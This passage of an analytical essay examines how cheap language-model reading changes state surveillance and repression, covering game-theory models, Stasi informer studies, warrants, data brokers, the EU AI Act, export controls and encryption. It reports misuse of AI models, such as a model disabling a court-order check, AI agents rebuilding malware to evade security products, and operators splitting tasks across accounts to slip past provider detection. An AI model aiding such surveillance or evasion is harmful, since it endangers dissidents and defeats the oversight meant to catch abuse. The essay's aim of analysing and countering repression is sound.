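The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts. Recorded political detentions there rose by about 0.1 a year per county, when the average was 0.13. That is only about 63 extra detentions a year across all the pilot counties. But the database, which a US congressional commission compiles from human rights groups' reports, surely misses many. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but he can't tell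 which from his data.

Language models should strengthen the mechanism Xu describes, because they can find determined opponents whom a keyword search would miss. It is therefore plausible that governments will again spend the savings on more repression. But his percentages are for databases and cameras in one country that already had a large police force.

### When protest gets cheaper too

The technologies that help police also help protesters, who can use a language model to translate leaflets, write software or plan a march. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory to work out what happens when technology makes both repression and protest easier.

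In their model, a government chooses how much effort r to put into preventive repression, which means stopping opponents before they can organise. An opposition group chooses how much effort p to put into mobilising people. The government stifles the group early with probability S(r). If that fails, the group brings the government down with probability G(p). The total chance that the government falls is

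[1 − S(r)] × G(p)

Each side also pays for its effort, and better technology lowers both prices. The government adds repression until the last unit costs as much as the protection it provides, and the opposition does the same with protest:

S′(r) × G(p) = cost of the last unit of repression

G′(p) × [1 − S(r)] = cost of the last unit of protest

S′ and G′ are the gains in probability from one more unit of effort. The government represses more when the opposition is likely to try harder, because each unit of repression then protects it from a greater danger. But the opposition tries less when the government is likely to repress more, because it then has less chance of using its preparations.

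In this model, better technology always increases preventive repression and the chance that the government stifles the opposition early. This holds even for a technology that helps only protesters, because the government responds to the new danger. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, depending on whether easier organising outweighs the greater fear of repression.

Technology can also raise or lower the chance that the government falls. Suppose the government used to stifle half of all opposition groups, and those that survived succeeded 20% of the time. Its chance of falling was 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If technology lets it stifle 70% of groups but raises the survivors' success rate to 40%, its chance of falling rises to 12%. If the survivors' success rate rises only to 30%, the government's chance of falling drops to 9%.

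Dragu and Lupu warn that statistics on killings and mass arrests may improve while people lose more freedom, because governments that prevent protests have fewer protesters to kill or arrest. Researchers who study only the protests that happened will also underestimate how well repression works, since they miss the groups that the police broke up early.

The model should apply to language models, since it depends on falling costs, not on any particular device. But it assumes that more repression always improves the government's chance of stifling the opposition, and it leaves out innocent bystanders whom a false alarm could turn into protesters. If Anastasopoulos and Lian are right about backlash, a government that uses an inaccurate detector more often because it is cheap could end up with more opponents. The government in the model also has to pay the agents who carry out repression and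 bear the losses when they disobey, and AI lowers these costs only for work that a machine can do.

### The damage informers did

Surveillance also does harm that police budgets don't record. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measures the effects that Stasi informers still had on East Germans after the state collapsed. East Berlin decided almost all policy centrally, but the Stasi's district offices had considerable freedom in how they ran surveillance, so the density of informers differed sharply between districts. The paper compares counties on opposite sides of district borders, where the border should have caused few other differences.

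A 2021 study found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average density, lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations after reunification. The same increase lowered their income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in heavily watched counties were also less likely to work for themselves and less interested in politics. The study attributes the economic harm mainly to lower education, which it attributes partly to the loss of trust.

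Economic damage on this scale can be a reason for a ruler not to watch everyone, but East Germans suffered most of it after their rulers had lost power. Surveillance by machines may also not cause the same damage. Someone who discovers that software has read her messages may trust the state less, but no friend has betrayed her. If machine reading doesn't harm personal trust as informers did, a government has one less reason for restraint. That would not hold where agencies use models to recruit informers, as the Chinese-speaking user tried to do in Syria.

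### Self-censorship

People who think the state may be watching often avoid lawful activities too, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after Snowden's leaks in June 2013. Reading them was as legal as before, and the NSA had already been collecting data for years, but readers now knew about it.

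Evidence from China supports this. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that both digital surveillance and surveillance by people deterred political participation, drawing on an experiment, a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 explosion in the port of Tianjin. He added that digital surveillance can expand rapidly without much resistance because it intrudes less on daily life.

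None of this work tested language models, but it suggests that people respond to what they believe about surveillance, whatever the technology. Hussain and Vincent cite a warning that language models could make political dissent cheap to classify and so lead people to censor themselves. A government might cause some of this self-censorship merely by announcing that it uses AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such claims the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching them.

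Cheap reading makes the bluff more believable because more of it is true. A government with a language model could send each of the 100,890 people flagged by the first detector a warning mentioning something they had written. At 100 tokens each, GPT-6 Luna could write all the warnings for about $5. Most of the warnings would go to innocent people, who might also fall silent.

The fear created by surveillance may not last. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue from evidence in China that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules partly because they monitor themselves and one another. The effect weakens as people get used to being watched and reassess the risk of disobeying. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect a sharper reversal once people see the system make mistakes, because those who had hidden their anger discover how many others share it. Their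 evidence is a few cases, chiefly the protests in China and Iran, which had many other causes. A government can revive the fear with occasional punishments, but it needs officers to carry them out.

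## Laws and safeguards that raise the cost

Laws and other safeguards can raise the cost of violating rights by making data harder to collect, penalising some uses, cutting off suppliers, or helping people keep their messages private. They can't make language models expensive again, because people have already downloaded good ones. A government that writes its own laws can also exempt itself from many of these measures.

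### Warrants

In the imaginary country of ten million adults, having a model read one person's messages for a year costs about 10 cents. If the police need a new warrant each year for each person they watch, and each warrant takes ten hours of officers' and magistrates' time at $10 an hour, the cost rises to just over $100 per person. Reading 10,000 suspects' messages then costs about $1 million a year and reading everyone's costs about $1 billion, so the government again has to choose whom to watch.

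A warrant adds much to the cost of watching each person only if it covers one person or a small group. An order for a whole programme adds to the fixed cost, which is tiny when divided among millions of people. US agencies use programme-wide approval to obtain foreigners' messages from American companies under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Each year, a special court approves certifications that set the scope of collection, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies don't need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

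Police who ask a company for every phone near a crime scene also search many people with one warrant. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court treated access to even two hours of one man's location data as a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court left open whether the warrant was valid. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the ruling will not help Chatrie himself, because courts admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. An officer who obtains too broad a warrant therefore risks little. But the ruling may also affect other searches that begin without a suspect, such as an order to Google to name everyone who searched for certain terms.

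Warrant rules apply to data, so they restrain police equally whether the police use Claude or a downloaded model. They achieve little where no court enforces them. Malian law required court orders for some records, but the consultant in Bamako had Claude turn off the check for those orders.

### Buying data without a warrant

American agencies can avoid seeking a judge's approval by buying data from brokers. Tech Policy Press (2026) writes that agencies now commonly buy data this way without a warrant, a court order or even a subpoena. FBI Director Kash Patel has confirmed that the FBI buys Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026) for 16 April.

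*Chatrie* did not settle whether the government also conducts a search when it buys data. Kagan rejected the idea that companies can freely pass users' private information on to the government, which supports the view that it does. But she also described police as intruding on privacy when they "demand" the information, and an agency that buys the information isn't demanding it.

Congress has come close to banning these purchases. In 2023 the House of Representatives added a ban to the annual defence bill without opposition, according to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, and it later passed a separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The Senate considered the same reform in 2024 (Demand Progress, 2026), but neither ban became law. Two bills in the current Congress would address the purchases, one led by Senator Ron Wyden and the other by Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee,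 according to the campaign group POGO. Wyden's bill would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers without a warrant, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren.

Supporters have tied the ban to the renewal of Section 702. The programme targets foreigners abroad but also picks up their conversations with Americans, which agencies can search without a warrant. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Common Dreams (2026) reported that in June 2026 seven Republican senators joined all but one of the Democrats to block an extension that did not require warrants. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection continues because the court approved a one-year certification in March.

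In November, supporters of Section 702 hoped to renew it through the defence bill before a new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who backs the programme, as warning that "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until 2027. As of 18 November, it was still undecided whether the bill would include the renewal.

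Campaigners now cite AI as a reason for reform. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says the government wants to use AI on data it obtained without a warrant about potentially millions of Americans. More than two dozen organisations told congressional leaders that AI tools made the need for reform "particularly acute", according to Common Dreams. The need is greater because AI makes reading data cheaper, so an agency that buys more than its analysts can read can now use AI to read it.

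An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law objects that warrant requirements would make intelligence collection more difficult, if not impossible. Reformers partly want it to be more difficult, but the requirements also create a real problem, because an analyst may not have the evidence for a warrant until he has searched an American's messages and discovered that a foreign government is threatening her. Wyden's bill has exceptions for emergencies.

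A warrant rule for searches would also have to cover models that read a whole database and return names nobody typed in. If it covered only searches for a particular American, an agency could use such a model to find thousands of Americans without a warrant. A ban on federal data purchases would still let private buyers use the same brokers.

### Data that companies do not keep

Google has done more than the Court to prevent a repeat of *Chatrie*. It used to keep a central database of the movements of hundreds of millions of users, and police searched it with warrants thousands of times a year. Google has since moved this data onto users' phones. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in his dissent that a warrant to Google for this data would now produce nothing.

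Data minimisation means collecting only the data a service needs and deleting it when the need ends. It makes data harder to get for everyone, including police with a valid warrant, foreign spies and thieves, whichever model they would have used to analyse it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to practise it.

But Google was only one of the companies collecting location data. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose app records customers' precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. A government can also order companies to keep data, or collect it directly, as Mali's government does from the phone networks. Data minimisation offers an employee little protection from an employer with a legitimate reason to keep years of email.

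### The EU's AI Act

Warrants and minimisation restrict access to data. The EU's AI Act restricts what people do with AI, so it mainly raises the costs of deciding and of exposure. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has banned several uses, including:

- social scoring, meaning rating people on their behaviour or personality over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did;
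- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- using faces or other biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, politics or trade union membership.

A company that breaks these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can face fines.

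Much of the surveillance that language models make cheap falls outside the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. A ministry that scored people's posts and then cut their benefits would probably break the ban on social scoring, but Article 5 does not ban an employer from using a model to search staff email for union organisers. It bans inferring emotions at work, but the European Commission's guidelines apply this only to biometric data such as faces and voices, not to sentiment analysis of text. Searching the email may still violate data protection or labour law.

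The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence agency can therefore use a model to read intercepted messages without complying with the Act. Police who use the same system to investigate ordinary crime must comply, because the system is then no longer used exclusively for exempt purposes. Governments have an incentive to describe their systems as serving national security.

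Much of the enforcement against face scraping has relied on the older GDPR. Clearview AI, an American company, has scraped billions of photographs for a face-search service. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, after France, Italy and Greece had each fined it €20 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. Even a large fine has little effect if a company has no European assets to seize.

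Member states can also challenge the EU's rules. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify participants. Civil rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act's restrictions on live face recognition in public. In June, a huge crowd marched through Budapest anyway. Police later said they would not punish participants, probably more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

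In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (Cooley (2026)). It postponed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, welfare, policing and migration. Some of these duties, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight, would make a discriminatory system easier to detect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so an employer that uses such a system to screen applicants has 16 more months without them. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official EU statement.

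The amendments also expand the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office and make it legally easier for companies to process personal data when testing for bias. New bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The bans may help people threatened with fake sexual images, but they don't affect surveillance of messages.

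Article 5 bans using certain AI systems as well as selling them, so in principle it covers someone in the EU who builds one from a downloaded open-weight model. But a regulator first has to learn that the system exists, and with no provider monitoring how the model is used, that usually takes a complaint, an inspection or a report from an insider.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May.

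The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe (Alain Berset's website). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. In June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* recorded the EU's ratification but no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU.

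Governments that join do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty also excludes national defence. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's main obligations directly or address the risks through other suitable measures, and the EU attached a declaration on this point when it ratified. The treaty can therefore give courts and parliaments in cooperative countries a standard to use, but it places few requirements on intelligence agencies. China and Iran have not signed it.

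Some other treaties may make repression easier. Ana Sofia Harrison and Marlena Wisniak warn in Tech Policy Press that counterterrorism resolutions, cybercrime conventions and Interpol help governments share information across borders. Repressive governments can use these channels to get data on critics abroad instead of collecting it themselves. Democracies could reduce this risk by refusing requests that look political, but their officials would have to spend time checking each one.

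### What providers could add

Usage policies and account bans make it harder for an agency to build and run a surveillance system, and publicity increases the harm it can expect if it is exposed. Anthropic also tries to recognise banned users who return. In two of the three linked Chinese police cases, it noticed the same commercial VPN connection. Banned users can still return easily, as the man with 29 accounts in Bangladesh did, and no provider can ban anyone from a model running on a police server.

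In October 2026, the Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen proposed stronger measures against transnational repression, based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should address human rights harms in which they are involved. The principles are not a treaty, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* summarises the proposals.

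The researchers want AI companies to report such abuse in a standard format. They think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be encountering operations like those Anthropic found, but nobody outside the companies can assess this. Standard reports might eventually show whether abuse is growing, which is impossible to tell from selected cases.

They also want companies to warn the people targeted. Google and Apple already tell users when they suspect a government is attacking their accounts. An AI company has a harder task, because the Uyghurs in a Chinese operator's files may never have used its service, so it may not have their addresses. Contacting them individually could also put them in more danger. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand. A warning could prompt exiles to question strangers who offer money, which would make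 informers harder to recruit even if the recruiter runs the model on his own machine.

One recommendation for detecting repressive uses of AI is to look for suspicious combinations of tasks rather than obvious words such as "dissident". The suggested tasks are monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics. Looking for combinations reduces the number of ordinary accounts flagged. Suppose a provider has 100 million ordinary accounts, and 1% of them do each task. Flagging a single task would give the provider a million accounts to check. If the four tasks occurred independently, only about one ordinary account would do them all.

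The four tasks don't occur independently, and some reporters do all of them, so a person still has to review the results. An operator can also divide the tasks among several accounts or use other software for some of them, as the Chinese-speaking recruiter who targeted people in Syria did to collect messages. The operator would still have to transfer work between accounts without leaving signs that connected them.

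The last proposal is for companies to preserve evidence. After a provider bans an agency's accounts, the provider's records may be the best proof of who ordered what, and routine deletion could destroy them. Preserving them conflicts with data minimisation, because they also contain information about the people targeted. A provider could reduce the danger to those people by keeping only the records from confirmed cases, restricting access to them, and deleting the rest as usual.

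In Citizen Lab's account, Anstis and Michaelsen write that governments' legal immunity, territorial limits on courts and geopolitical interests all make it hard for victims to get justice. They want clearer human rights obligations across borders and stronger UN review, and they want democracies to put victims' safety ahead of the strategic importance of the government responsible. According to the summary, no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI to the proposals had been found as of 8 November.

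### Export controls

Governments can also require a licence before a company sells surveillance equipment abroad, which raises the buyer's fixed cost. Since 2021, EU rules have allowed authorities to require a licence for cyber-surveillance products that a customer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations, even if the products are not on the usual control list. The United States puts some foreign companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can supply to them. It added the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group in 2021.

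These controls have changed some companies' behaviour. The United States listed the network equipment company Sandvine in February 2024, saying that Egypt had used its products to monitor and censor the web. Sandvine said it would withdraw from dozens of countries, and the United States removed it from the list that October. Such pressure works best on a company that depends on American suppliers or customers, and another vendor can still replace a company that withdraws.

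AI coding weakens controls on finished products. The Malian intelligence service did not need an export licence for Lakana 360, because a consultant in Bamako built it with a subscription to Claude. The model provider's terms took the place of an export control, but only after he had built the platform.

Governments can't use a licence to recall a model that people have already downloaded, and they have hesitated to restrict open-weight releases. A January 2025 US rule on exporting the parameters of the most advanced models exempted open-weight ones, and the Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. Controls on AI chips can slow the training of large models, but reading the imaginary country's messages takes only 16 servers, which a determined government could probably buy or smuggle.

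### Encryption

People who cannot rely on a court or a company to protect their data can make it harder to collect by using an encrypted app. A government that wants to read their messages then generally has to get into somebody's phone or account, which makes it too expensive to watch everyone. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that NSO Group charged governments $650,000 to break into ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 set-up fee. At $65,000 a phone, breaking into the phones of 10,000 suspects would cost $650 million, while having a model read the messages would add $1,000.

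Getting past security safeguards has long taken work, and AI may be reducing that work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group also bypassed WhatsApp's encryption by linking victims' accounts to devices it controlled, then copied their conversations in bulk. It targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way.

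Governments can also exploit people's desire for protection. An Iranian user had Claude help build web pages that offered tools for getting round censorship but delivered malware to visitors in Iran. One program recorded what people typed while they had Telegram's desktop app open, and encryption can't protect text that spyware copies before the app encrypts it.

Encryption does not hide where a phone is or, on an ordinary network, that its owner is using an encrypted app. Lakana 360 flags people who use encryption or a VPN, which helps the police most when few people do. If nearly everyone uses an encrypted app by default, the police can no longer use the flag to pick out dissidents, so ordinary users protect dissidents by using the same app.

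A government can ban encrypted apps or demand access to them. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. Dictatorships can go further and punish people for having the software. But each ban also hurts the government, because banks, businesses and officials rely on encryption too.

### Posting less

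Posting less makes identification harder, as Lermen and colleagues' test on film forums showed. Leaving out revealing details also helps, because a few posts usually reveal more than the rest. A dissident can criticise a minister at length under a new name and reveal little about herself if she never mentions her street, her job or her twins.

This precaution works against any model, downloaded or not, but she has to start early because she cannot withdraw posts that somebody has already copied. Her friends may also reveal what she leaves out. If she is a well-known writer, her prose may identify her, since the newest models can recognise some authors by their writing. She could publish less or have a model on her own computer rewrite her drafts, though none of the tests described here measured how well rewriting hides an author.

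If many people respond by not writing at all, the government has silenced them without paying for any arrests. Individual precautions also require constant attention from the people at risk, while an agent can search every post they have ever made for one mistake.
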